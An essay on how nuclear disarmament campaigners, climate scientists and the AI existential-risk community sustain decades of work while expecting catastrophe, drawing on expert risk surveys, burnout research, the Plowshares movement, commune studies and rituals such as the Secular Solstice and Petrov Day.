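# How communities sustain long-term work when they expect catastrophe

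## The communities and the dangers they face

Nuclear disarmament campaigners, climate scientists and people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects) often expect the disaster they are trying to prevent, or at least think it quite possible. Many have still kept at the work for decades. Sociologists of apocalyptic movements, psychologists who study activists and members of these communities have tried to explain how people keep going, and why some break down, give up or end up in a group that harms them.

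### Three communities

The disarmament movement is the oldest of these communities. It began within months of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, when scientists who had helped to build the bomb started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and argued for international control of the weapon. Mass protests followed in the late 1950s and again in the early 1980s. Members fear nuclear war, whether started deliberately or by accident. Most of their work is unspectacular: counting warheads, lobbying legislators, drafting treaty language, giving talks in schools, and standing at vigils. A minority block gates or break into bases, and some go to prison for it.

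Climate science is older than any of this, but its best-known community formed around the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. IPCC authors are volunteers, most of whom work at universities and research institutes. They run models, measure forests and ice, teach, and read many other people's papers. Few of them expect human extinction, but they do expect warming to flood coasts, ruin harvests and drive people from their homes, and to do more damage with every fraction of a degree.

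The existential risk community is the youngest and smallest. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces its central fear to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who took up I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine cleverer than its makers would design still cleverer ones. Organisations devoted to the problem date from about 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its present meaning in 2002. Members also work on engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but they now focus mostly on artificial intelligence. They test AI models for dangerous behaviour, try to work out what happens inside them, draft regulation and award grants.

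Some do this inside the companies that build the systems they fear. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and both companies continued building AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both, publicly accused them of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. Klainerman reports that Coxon's thread drew more than 170 million views within days. The nearest parallel in the other two communities is the atomic scientists of 1945, although they had finished building the bomb before they started to campaign against it.

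### How likely members think catastrophe is

Climate scientists have said most directly what they expect. In 2024 the *Guardian* journalist Damian Carrington wrote to everyone he could find an address for who had been a lead author or review editor on an IPCC report since 2018, 843 people in total. Common Dreams counted 383 replies and Table.Media's *Survey* (2024) counted 380, about 45% of those contacted. Of those who replied, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming by 2100. Only 6% thought the world could still limit warming to 1.5°C, the more ambitious target of the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

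Three years earlier, the journal *Nature* had polled a narrower group, the 233 living scientists who wrote the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science. Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021) reports that 92 people replied, about 40%, and that six in ten of them expected at least 3°C of warming. More than a fifth of the respondents expected nations to hold warming to 2°C. The two polls do not establish a trend, since they used different thresholds and reached different people.

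*Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed survey, gives a fuller picture, though its response rate was lower, at 23%. It drew 211 responses from IPCC authors across all working groups. Their median expectation was a peak of 2.7°C of warming by 2100, roughly where national policies then in force would lead. Yet two-thirds thought the world would reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions before 2085, which in the IPCC's own scenarios usually goes with less than 2°C. These answers are somewhat inconsistent, and respondents may distrust the scenarios or be more hopeful about one question than the other. Authors who study the damage from climate change put the chance of reaching 3°C at 60%, while those who study solutions put it at 40%, but the groups did not differ reliably on the other three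 questions.

Estimates of the danger from AI are much less precise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading venues; 2,778 took part, 15% of those contacted. Separate subsets of respondents received three different wordings of a question about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for two wordings and 10% for the third, which asked about humans failing to control advanced AI. Across these and a related question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. Most were still optimistic on balance, with 68% saying that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

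The median doesn't show how widely the researchers' answers varied. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to the 1,321 answers to the most general wording of the question to compare them with the answers of AI systems. Even after he set aside the most extreme tenth, the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. They would not vary this much if the researchers had all understood the question in the same way and had the same evidence. Grace and colleagues warn that wording can change such estimates a great deal, and cite a related study in which college graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked.

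In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking AI researchers for a probability of extinction. They argue that the question treats researchers as prophets and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. In the summer of 2024 they sent their own survey to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%, and 4,260 replies were usable. When asked what one thing worried them most, about 3% of respondents named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use, misuse or misinformation. Most respondents (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

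These findings conflict less than the debate about them suggests. A person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about deepfakes, because one question asks for a probability and the other for a single worst worry. O'Donovan and colleagues do establish that most AI researchers do not organise their working lives around the risk of human extinction. A minority do, and their estimates of that risk are higher, often a quarter or more. This is to be expected, since the estimate is usually what brought them into the field.

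More recent figures come from a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 chosen experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that, before 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that machines match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Using a hand-picked panel avoids the bias that arises when only some of the people invited to a survey reply, but the choice of experts can also bias the results.

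*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much that matters. It reports a survey that asked the audience of a Harvard event on the subject a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Before anyone spoke, the median answer was already in the 40% to 60% range.

Disarmament campaigners seldom use percentages. Nuclear specialists who have given an estimate tend to put the chance of an event that kills ten million people at a few per cent over about twenty years. "Expecting catastrophe" therefore means different things in different communities. For a climate scientist, it can mean thinking that serious harm is the most likely outcome. For many people in the other two communities, it means thinking that something far worse has perhaps one chance in twenty, or one in four, and finding that intolerable.

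### Burnout, fatalism and the high-control group

Prolonged stress at work causes burnout, which has three parts in the psychologist Christina Maslach's standard definition: exhaustion that rest does not cure, cynicism about the work and the people in it, and a sense of achieving nothing. Someone who is exhausted but still believes in the project has only the first part.

The experience of Erika Berenguer, an Oxford ecologist who studies fire in the Amazon, illustrates how burnout can start. In 2015 she slept and woke in smoke while about a million hectares of forest burned, according to an extract from a *Nature* feature published by the Environmental Change Institute. A colleague later told her that she was feeling grief. After another fire season in 2023, she came out in itchy blisters and then needed treatment for a disorder of the stomach muscles. She has spoken of the pain of being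 unable to change what she sees, which is close to the sense of ineffectiveness in burnout. Her account lacks the cynicism, however, as she said that detaching from the problem was not an option. She also noticed that the risk forms she fills in before fieldwork cover only physical hazards.

Fatalism is the belief that nothing one does can change the outcome. A campaigner who thinks nuclear war more likely than not, but still writes to her member of parliament, is a pessimist. She becomes a fatalist if she stops writing because she believes nothing parliament does can prevent the war. The 94% of IPCC authors in the *Guardian* survey who did not think 1.5°C achievable are not fatalists on that ground alone, since they may well believe that the difference between 2.4°C and 2.7°C still depends on what people do. The political scientist Peter Newell argued against fatalism in The Conversation,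 writing that "if we don't try at all, nothing will change." Respondents to *Nature*'s poll were pessimistic, yet two-thirds of them engaged in some form of climate advocacy, and a quarter of those had joined demonstrations.

A high-control group, or "cult" in plain language, governs its members' time, ties, money and beliefs so closely that doubting or leaving becomes very hard. The standard case is the Peoples Temple, the American congregation of the preacher Jim Jones. Jones moved his followers from Indiana to northern California in 1965, partly because he expected a nuclear war. By the time they were living at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, members had signed over their property and income, and the leadership held their passports. A member who stopped believing in 1978 had no money, no friends outside and no way home. Many armies and monasteries ask for long hours and deep loyalty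 without this degree of control, so a better sign of a high-control group is how much a member would lose by saying "I think we're wrong" or by leaving.

### What sets this work apart

Nurses, soldiers and social workers also burn out, and demanding employers in any field can become controlling. But three features make work against catastrophe harder to sustain than most work.

People working to prevent a catastrophe cannot see their success the way a firefighter can see a house still standing. If a nuclear war does not happen, nobody can say which treaty or petition, if any, prevented it. In climate work, conditions can get worse even when the work succeeds. In 2021 the United Nations Environment Programme projected 2.7°C of warming from the commitments that nations had announced, while another analysis gave 2.4°C if countries followed through on their latest pledges. Someone who spends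 a career helping to achieve that 0.3°C difference will still live in a hotter world with worse floods, and will have to rely on models to estimate how much worse the floods might have been.

The deadline is also uncertain. Nuclear war has no expected date. Climate deadlines are less firm than the slogans suggest, and Charles Koven, an IPCC author, is encouraged by results indicating that temperatures level off quickly once emissions stop, so late effort still counts. AI has many forecast dates, and they shift. In 2022 the combined forecast of AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060; a year later the date was 2047. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked about every *occupation* instead, their combined forecast was 2116. They also expected AI to need 27 years to solve famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize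 problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Such uncertainty makes it hard to decide about a pension or a child, or to judge whether to sprint or pace oneself.

Outsiders may also not share the community's belief. This is least a problem for climate scientists, who more often struggle with people who agree but do little. Disarmament campaigners face governments that fear nuclear war as much as they do but conclude that nuclear weapons prevent it. People who fear AI face doubt from eminent scientists and from their own colleagues. Klainerman, a mathematician who doubts that AI can sustain its own improvement, calls predictions that it will soon kill everyone irresponsible and expects a moralising movement modelled on climate activism. People who hear such objections often enough may gradually spend more of their time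 with those who agree with them.

People in these communities can easily misjudge what others think. Wynes and colleagues asked IPCC authors to give their own answers and to guess their peers' answers, and the two were closely correlated. Authors with extreme views in either direction tended to think they were near the middle of the group. Small groups whose members mostly talk to each other have little reason to expect to judge better than these scientists, who review one another's drafts.

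There are five competing explanations for what keeps people going when they expect catastrophe: close community with its rituals and sacrifices, hope of success, duty that does not depend on success, facing fear and grief together, and ordinary working lives supported by lasting organisations. The disagreements are about whether persistence depends on expecting to succeed, whether the belief or the job causes the distress, what happens when a predicted date passes, and when a close group becomes abusive or violent.

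## The case for close communities, ritual and sacrifice

A person who expects a nuclear war, and whose friends do not, has trouble continuing to believe it. Her neighbours plan their retirements, her colleagues change the subject, and within a year or two she may stop campaigning without ever deciding that she was wrong. She seems more likely to continue if she lives with people who expect the same war, mourns and celebrates with them, and has given up a career to be there. Those who explain persistence by community attribute it mostly to these circumstances, and much less to temperament or to how good anyone thinks the odds are.

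### How a group holds its members

The theory began with the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who asked in *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968) why a few nineteenth-century American communes lasted for generations while most broke up quickly. She studied 30 communes and counted as successes the nine that survived for at least 25 years. Those nine had asked far more of their members than the other 21. As Rubin, Willis and Ludwig explain in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (2019), Kanter considered members committed when what they wanted to do matched what they had to do for the group.

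A commune has to get its members to stay, get on with one another and keep the rules, and Kanter found two practices for each problem. To make members stay, a commune can ask them to sacrifice something, such as alcohol or sex, and to invest something, such as property they will not get back. Both make it harder to leave. To bind members to one another, it can have them renounce outside ties and fill their days with shared work, meals, songs and festivals, which she called communion. In her account, members are most likely to keep the rules when they feel they belong to something much greater than themselves and when the group has broken down their pride and privacy, which she called mortification. At Oneida, a commune in New York State, members sat in silence while others listed their faults. Abusive groups use many of the same practices.

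Sacrifice can strengthen people's commitment to a cause, even though people usually want less of a thing when its price goes up. *Strategic Changes and Cultural Adaptations* (Nepstad and Vinthagen, 2008) argues that people who have given up a lot to take part have a greater stake in the outcome, because failure would make their sacrifice pointless. An engineer who left a good salary to lobby for arms control has to face the thought, whenever he considers quitting, that he gave up the money for nothing. An economist would call this the sunk-cost fallacy, but it can still keep him from quitting.

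Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In a 1959 study, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills randomly assigned 63 college women to an embarrassing initiation, a mild one or none, then played each of them a dull recording of the discussion group she was about to join. The women who had gone through the embarrassing initiation liked the group best. Because the assignment was random, the embarrassment itself must have raised their opinion. But Aronson and Mills measured that opinion within the hour, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts for decades, as a movement would need it to.

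These practices explain why people stay in a group, but not why an unusual belief continues to seem true to them. To explain that, sociologists borrow an idea that Peter Berger developed in the 1960s. Berger argued that every picture of the world, ordinary or strange, needs a plausibility structure, a circle of people and practices that makes it feel real and reasonable. Beliefs that everyone shares get this support automatically from newspapers and small talk. A minority belief has to get it from a few people, who mostly supply it in passing. People who expect nuclear war, for example, reinforce that belief at supper by asking who is driving to the vigil, which presupposes the danger, rather than by arguing that war is likely. If the circle breaks up, the belief may start to look eccentric even though the evidence for it hasn't changed.

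A plausibility structure sustains false beliefs as well as true ones. If someone has grown surer over ten years in a close group that disaster is coming, her growing confidence is therefore little evidence that it is. This doesn't matter for explaining what keeps people at work, but it matters a great deal for judging whether the work is worth doing.

### The Plowshares communities

Among people who fear catastrophe, these ideas have been applied most fully to the American Plowshares movement. Its members, mostly Catholics, enter weapons plants and military bases, hammer on the weapons, pour out their own blood and wait for the police. The name comes from the prophet Isaiah's vision of nations beating their swords into ploughshares. In September 1980 eight people, including the priests Daniel and Philip Berrigan, carried out the first such action on the nose cones of nuclear warheads at a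 General Electric plant in Pennsylvania.

Nepstad's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* (2008) begins with a later protest. On a Sunday morning in October 2002, three Dominican nuns aged between 54 and 67 cut through the gates of a missile silo in Colorado. They hammered on the tracks that pull the lid off the silo, poured blood in the shape of a cross, and then prayed and sang. Nearly an hour passed before Air Force personnel surrounded them at gunpoint. The nuns received prison sentences of 30 to 41 months. Two of them lived at Jonah House, the community at the centre of the movement.

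Many Plowshares members take part in more than one action. At Philip Berrigan's trial in 1997, prosecutors pulled a record showing nearly forty arrests in thirty years and more than ten years in prison (Nepstad 2008, *Sustaining Commitment*). *A History of the Plowshares Movement*, by the participant Art Laffin (2019), adds that the priest Carl Kabat had served close to 18 years for his actions and that the nun Anne Montgomery had taken part in six. Laffin counted 101 Plowshares and related actions by 2019, 58 of them in the United States. In the wider peace movement, a third of organisations disbanded in the early 1990s, when the Cold War ended and most people stopped worrying about nuclear weapons.

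To find out what kept these activists committed, Nepstad did fieldwork between 2000 and 2003, starting at Jonah House and at gatherings of the Atlantic Life Community, a network of Catholic resisters on the East Coast. She then mailed activists a survey about their beliefs, religious practices and history of protest. She collected 54 surveys and, according to the Times Higher Education review of her book, 35 interviews. The interviews took place in the United States and Europe and lasted one to three hours. She checked what people told her against trial transcripts, criminal records, newsletters and letters. She interviewed nobody who was in prison or facing charges, which excluded some of the people then suffering the most serious consequences of their commitment.

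She concluded that the American movement survived because its leaders built communities that worked as plausibility structures. Ritual and daily life in these communities strengthened three kinds of commitment, which overlap with those found in the communes.

Normative commitment is the sense that one ought to go on. The Plowshares communities build it mainly through prayer and the Bible. Common Dreams reported on a July 2010 commemoration in Tennessee where John Schuchardt, one of the original eight, recalled that the group had met, prayed and studied scripture together for about nine months, and had also discussed practical matters. The Berrigans read the Gospels as the story of a man whom the state executed for resisting it. They also said that when Jesus drove the moneychangers out of the Temple, he shut down a system that exploited the poor rather than merely asking for lower prices.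 Someone who spends months with people who read the Gospels this way begins to see damaging a missile as something a Christian should do.

Affective commitment is attachment to the other members of a group. In October 2019, during the trial of seven activists who had entered the Kings Bay submarine base, about a hundred supporters gathered in a church in Brunswick, Georgia, to hear Laffin speak. He first asked for a standing ovation for the defendants. Then he read out the names of some twenty dead members, invited the audience to call out others, and said that the dead were cheering them on. Later he asked everyone who had taken part in a Plowshares action to stand. Anyone deciding whether to leave this movement has to think about leaving the people in that church and, in a sense, the dead as well.

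Continuance commitment comes from sacrifice, as it did in the communes. People risk their safety or lose a career or a relationship for the cause, and the more of their ordinary life they have lost, the less attractive it is to go back. Plowshares activists sacrifice a great deal, since their prison sentences average between one and two years and a felony record rules out much of ordinary life afterwards.

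The Berrigans served prison terms for burning and pouring blood on draft files during the Vietnam War. After their release, they planned to use similar tactics again, but thought that people could not live that way without strong support. Philip Berrigan and his wife Elizabeth McAlister, a former nun, founded Jonah House in Baltimore in 1973. They modelled it on the houses of the Catholic Worker, Dorothy Day's movement, which had fed and sheltered the destitute since the 1930s. Residents live in voluntary poverty, pool what they have, and for years supported themselves by painting houses, so a resident who goes to prison does not risk defaulting on a mortgage or losing an employer.

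The Berrigans also organised retreats for resistance communities along the East Coast, and the Atlantic Life Community grew out of these. People from scattered houses meet for a few days to pray, study and discuss what they have done and might do next. Retreats often end with a protest, and several are held on occasions such as Holy Week or the August anniversaries of the atomic bombings. Someone from a small house in a town that ignores her can spend those days among many people doing similar work.

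According to Nepstad, people leave movements like this one for three main reasons: new responsibilities such as children or a job, burnout, and weakening ties to other activists. Driscoll's (2020) review of research on committed activists who drop out gives much the same causes, with isolation and family or health problems prominent. The communities tried to address each of these causes in practical ways. They looked after children, shared money, visited prisoners and supported prisoners' families. After McAlister hammered on a B-52 bomber at an Air Force base in New York State in 1983, she spent about two years in prison, while her husband and the rest of Jonah House looked after the couple's three children, the youngest a toddler. To counter burnout, the communities offered emotional support, retreats, and a religious idea of witness in which an action was not judged by its results.

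This is a persuasive account of how Jonah House worked, and the practical help is probably its most convincing part. A parent facing two years in prison needs somebody to collect the children from school. The account is weaker as proof that community causes persistence. Someone prepared to go to prison for hammering on a bomber was unusually committed before she moved into a shared house, and may have moved in for that reason. Nepstad also did not follow a group of people forward from their first action, so her surveys and interviews cannot show what share of those who joined were still active ten years later, or whether those who lived in community were more likely to stay active than those who lived alone.

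The movement is also small. Nepstad put it at about 200 participants over nearly three decades, and Laffin at "more than 200" eleven years later. Laffin also conceded that keeping such a community together "is certainly not problem-free." A way of life that sustains a couple of hundred extraordinary people may be of little use to an organisation that needs several thousand competent ones. Plowshares groups in Sweden, which kept the tactics but changed much else, eventually collapsed.

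### Costly demands and the life of communes

Communes offer a better test, because there are many of them and researchers can count how long each one lasted. The original study provides only limited evidence, however. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) point out in *Where Have All the Communes Gone* that all nine of its long-lived communes were religious. Their faith may have held them together, rather than the demands that came with it. Rubin and colleagues review further criticisms, including that the study counted a commune as celibate throughout even if it practised celibacy for only part of its life. Another critic they review, John Hall, reanalysed the data and found that a shared ethnic background was also associated with strong commitment. Many of the communes that lasted were groups of German-speaking immigrants who knew nobody else in the country.

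In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tried to separate the effect of a commune's demands from the effect of its members' faith. They gathered records of the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes had imposed on members, from limits on food and dress to restrictions on contact with outsiders. Their theory, costly signalling, differs from the sunk-cost account in that the sacrifice need not change anybody's mind. A commune that shares its food and labour attracts people who would like to eat without working. Demanding rules deter them, because such rules are worth keeping only to someone who really believes. Those who remain can then recognise one another as sincere and trust one another.

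Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer. Among secular communes, which generally did not last as long as religious ones, the number of demands made no detectable difference. Sosis, drawing on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, has suggested that this is because a religious rule rests on a claim nobody can check, such as that God wants it, while members can examine the reasons for a secular rule and find them poor. If a socialist commune bans alcohol because drink makes people idle, a member who drinks and works hard gives the others reason to doubt the ban.

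Catholic religious orders seem to follow a similar pattern. Many orders relaxed their rules on dress, enclosure and obedience after the 1960s, and their membership then fell fast. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reports that several studies attribute the decline to the loss of practices that had held the orders together for centuries. A cautious reader would not rely heavily on this evidence alone, because in the same years women gained access to universities and careers, for which a convent had once been the main alternative.

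Research on modern communes points the other way. Bader and colleagues determined whether 454 communes listed in a 1995 directory still existed in 2000. The survival rate was 86% for religious communes and 78% for the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other features. Joining fees, shared income and frequent shared meals also made no significant difference. The communes that survived were older and larger, with an average of 21 members, compared with 10 for those that folded. Owning the land multiplied the odds of survival by about two and a half. One California commune, for example, closed because somebody sold the land it stood on.

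This seriously weakens the view that ritual and sacrifice matter most, but does not refute it. Five years is a short time, and missing answers cut the main analysis to 233 communes, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The directory also left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian group that has lived communally for centuries, where the theory should hold best. Adjusting for age may also hide part of the effect of faith, because if faith had helped a commune reach its fortieth year, the analysis would attribute some of that benefit to the commune's age.

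Rubin and colleagues studied satisfaction instead of survival. They surveyed communities in the same organisation's directory and received 215 usable responses, usually from one spokesperson per community. The number of demands a community made of new members was unrelated to the spokesperson's satisfaction with how it made decisions. Satisfaction was almost a point higher, on a ten-point scale, in communities whose members were equal and had no leader. But hardly any of the communities made demands as hard as giving up alcohol or all one's property. The survey therefore mainly compared lighter demands, such as signing a contract, and is a poor test of what happens when people give up everything they own. Satisfaction with decision-making is also a weak measure of whether members will stay for life.

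The evidence in this literature is stronger for human ties than for sacrifices. Bader and colleagues cite a study of communes by Benjamin Zablocki, who asked members whom they loved. The more often other members named a person, the less likely that person was to leave, and this was the best single predictor of leaving. People working against nuclear war or AI are probably not very different in this respect.

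### Secular ritual

Few climate scientists or AI researchers will found a community like Jonah House, and many are not religious, but they can still hold ceremonies. The psychologist Sarah Charles and colleagues have compared Christian services in Britain with those of the Sunday Assembly, a network of non-religious congregations that meet to sing and hear talks. People in both settings reported feeling closer to the others afterwards, by a similar amount. So belief in God does not appear necessary for a ritual to make people feel closer on the day. The comparison does not show whether that feeling keeps anyone in a difficult job.

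People in the existential risk community have invented two ceremonies. One is the Secular Solstice, which Raymond Arnold first held in New York in 2011 for readers of LessWrong, a website about reasoning and the dangers of AI. Groups in other cities have since taken it up. It takes place in December and usually lasts an evening. The audience begins by singing cheerful songs in a lit room. The songs and speeches then turn to winter, death and the chance that humanity will not survive, while the organisers gradually put out the lights. Somebody gives a speech by a single candle and blows it out, and everyone sits in the dark. Then the lights come back, and the last songs are about what people have already overcome and the future they might build. One of these, Arnold's "Brighter Than Today", has become a regular part of the ceremony.

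The event offers a good deal of communion and some sense of belonging to a larger story, since the programme often runs from the Stone Age to the distant future. It requires almost no sacrifice. A sceptic can go along for the music, so attendance is weak evidence of commitment, and costly signalling theory would predict little effect. Defenders could answer that the dark part gives people who spend the rest of the year discussing extinction in quantitative terms a few minutes when they don't have to pretend to be calm about it. Those who hear the speech also know that everyone around them heard it, so they know that others share their private fear.

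Petrov Day, on 26 September, commemorates Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the holiday in 2007. Small groups meet in people's homes, light candles and take turns reading aloud from a booklet about the history of technology and war. In some versions, two parties in different places each have a button that will end the other's celebration, and the aim is for nobody to press it.

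LessWrong has tried this on a larger scale. In 2019 its administrators gave 125 users codes that could take down the site's front page for a day, and nobody used them. The next year they gave codes to 270 users, and the page went down when one of them was tricked into entering his code by a fake message from the site. In the long argument that followed, some members thought he had let the community down, and others thought a game with a website was too unlike a missile bunker to teach anything. The incident clearly showed how a false message can set off a disaster, but it had mixed results as a ritual of trust. A person who already felt on the edge of the group might well have felt less a part of it afterward.

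The disarmament movement has much older and graver ceremonies. Every 6 August, thousands of people gather in the Peace Memorial Park in Hiroshima. Officials place an updated register of the dead in the cenotaph, and at 8.15, the minute the bomb exploded, a bell rings and the crowd stands in silence. The mayor reads a declaration calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and two children read a commitment to peace. In the evening people float paper lanterns down the river. Nagasaki holds a ceremony three days later, with silence at 11.02 and a pledge read by a survivor. Survivors in both cities tell their stories to school groups and other visitors throughout the year. Campaigners elsewhere hold vigils on the same dates, including at the Pentagon.

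At these events, unlike at the Solstice or Petrov Day, survivors describe a catastrophe they lived through: the thirst, the skin hanging from people's arms, the classmates who did not come home. Listeners do not need a forecast to find it real. By 2025, however, fewer than 100,000 recognised survivors were still alive, and their average age was about 86. Since 2012, Hiroshima has been training younger people to learn a particular survivor's story and tell it on his or her behalf.

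There is little evidence that any of these ceremonies keeps people in the work. No published study appears to have tested whether people who attend a Solstice, a Petrov Day gathering or an August vigil stay longer than colleagues who don't. The annual crowd in Hiroshima is weak evidence, because a city government runs the ceremony and would hold it even if campaigners were losing heart. Nihon Hidankyo, the national organisation of atomic bomb survivors, is a stronger example. Its members have campaigned since 1956, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, but they have had reasons to persist that didn't come from ceremonies. Several of its local groups have closed as their members aged, even though the ceremonies continued.

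The effect of ritual is also hard to isolate in the existential risk community. Many of those who go to a Solstice in Berkeley also share houses, work in the same few organisations and date one another, and some have promised to give away a tenth of their income. They would lose friends, and possibly a home, if they left the field. These ties resemble those at Jonah House much more closely than an evening of songs does, and they could explain why people stay even without the ritual. A study of people who moved away but kept the same kind of job would help to separate the effects of the ties from those of the ritual.

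## The case for keeping up hope of success

People also leave causes when they stop believing the work will achieve anything, even if they like the other members. *Scared stiff* (1986), an article by Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, appeared when the campaign for a nuclear freeze was losing supporters. It reported that people who had drifted out of anti-nuclear work talked about futility and helplessness even more often than about fear. On this view, people stay while they believe the work can succeed and can see some sign of progress, and friendship won't make up for years of effort with nothing to show. Leaders therefore have to protect that belief by choosing goals that members can reach, telling them when they have reached one, and describing the world they are working towards.

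Sandman and Valenti relied partly on a 1983 study in which the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared anti-nuclear activists with the general public. The activists thought nuclear war was more likely than other people did, and worried about it more. But they were also more likely to think that it could be prevented and that ordinary citizens would make the difference. The comparison does not show whether campaigning attracts people who already feel effective or makes them feel that way. Sandman and Valenti thought it did both.

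### Benford's four vocabularies of motive

The sociologist Robert Benford spent four years in the field with the disarmament movement to find out how its members persuaded one another to act. Benford and Hunt (1992) describe their method in *Dramaturgy and Social Movements*. To study this movement and five others, they openly took part in the groups' activities, interviewed members and read their documents. Benford was interested in the movement's vocabulary of motive, the sociological term for the reasons a group accepts for doing something. Members use these reasons to recruit people and to explain themselves to a husband or a colleague who asks why they bother.

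Groups sometimes police the reasons people give for taking part. At a campus rally against apartheid, Benford and Hunt heard a woman under arrest tell a reporter that she was there because it was "what's happening". An organiser pushed between her and the camera and began to talk about the university's investments in South Africa.

In *You Could Be the 100th Monkey*, Benford (1993) identified four vocabularies in the disarmament movement, and examples of each are easy to find.

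Severity is how bad the danger is. The best-known appeal to severity is the speech that Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, gave in towns across the United States in the early 1980s. She described what a small nuclear warhead would do if it exploded right there, at that moment. Insiders called the speech the "bombing run", and thousands of activists said it had brought them into the movement.

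Urgency is about why people should act now. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A research-based guide to building a safer future* (2025), which advises campaigners on what to say to the American public, appealed to urgency when it warned that arms treaties would soon expire just as a new arms race was starting.

Efficacy is about whether acting will make any difference. Benford took his title from Keyes's *The Hundredth Monkey*, a small book against nuclear weapons that Keyes asked readers to copy and give away. It describes monkeys on a Japanese island who learned, one by one, to wash the dirt off sweet potatoes. Keyes asks the reader to suppose that 99 monkeys had learned by a certain morning, and that one more then did. In the story, almost every monkey suddenly knew how after that. The lesson for a hesitant recruit is that her support might be what brings in everybody else.

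Propriety is about whether acting is right, or a duty. In 1985 Benford and Hunt were among about 175 people at a peace camp near the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. Two survivors of the atomic bombings told their stories. Then an American who had filmed Hiroshima's damage from the air soon after the explosion began to speak, broke down and embraced them. Most of the crowd wept. The host called it a wonderful occasion and told people to take its spirit home and put it to work. Benford and Hunt thought the event taught propriety, by showing what others had sacrificed for peace, and also efficacy, since even a man from the other side had changed his mind.

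### How alarm weakens hope

These reasons can interfere with one another. *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a later review (Benford and Snow 2000), reports that when activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, they themselves came to feel less able to do anything about it. A speaker may tell audiences twice a week for years that war could start by accident this month and would kill nearly everyone in the room. A letter to Congress seems far too small and slow to solve the problem she describes.

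Audiences had the same trouble. By 1984 Jane Wales, who ran Physicians for Social Responsibility, the group Caldicott had revived, thought the time for the "bombing run" speech had passed. She said she knew this when somebody interrupted it to ask, "We know all that, but what can we do?" Sandman and Valenti explained such reactions with the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's idea of psychic numbing. People who can neither bear a fear nor act on it stop feeling it. Keeping it out of mind takes energy they might have used to act, and hearing about more horrors deepens the numbness.

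The experiments of the time gave this explanation little support. A well-known 1953 study found that a mild talk was more effective than a frightening one about oral cancer at getting schoolchildren to brush their teeth. But two reviews in the early 1980s concluded that more frightening messages generally changed people's behaviour more. Sandman and Valenti replied that those experiments had mostly tried to alarm unworried students about things like seat belts and tetanus shots, and that hardly anyone had studied people who were already terrified. They called their conclusion a wager. Benford's observation is more relevant to persistence, because it concerns committed people over several years, but it comes from one researcher's fieldwork in one movement.

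According to Benford and Snow, activists who had come to doubt that their actions could make a difference overcame this by talking more about their duty to act. This is a problem for the view that hope is what keeps people going, since these activists relied on duty instead.

Other remedies aimed to strengthen hope directly. Sandman and Valenti advised organisers to talk less about blast and burns and more about anger at those responsible, love for particular people and places, and things to do. A newcomer's first task should be easy and public, and should have a visible result. One peace group that Benford and Hunt studied shows what can happen when supporters no longer have such tasks. It had drawn hundreds of people at short notice to sit-ins and street theatre, but in 1983 it began reorganising itself and offered supporters only meetings, which most of them found boring. The group disbanded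 six months later, after completing the reorganisation.

### Winnable goals and reports of progress

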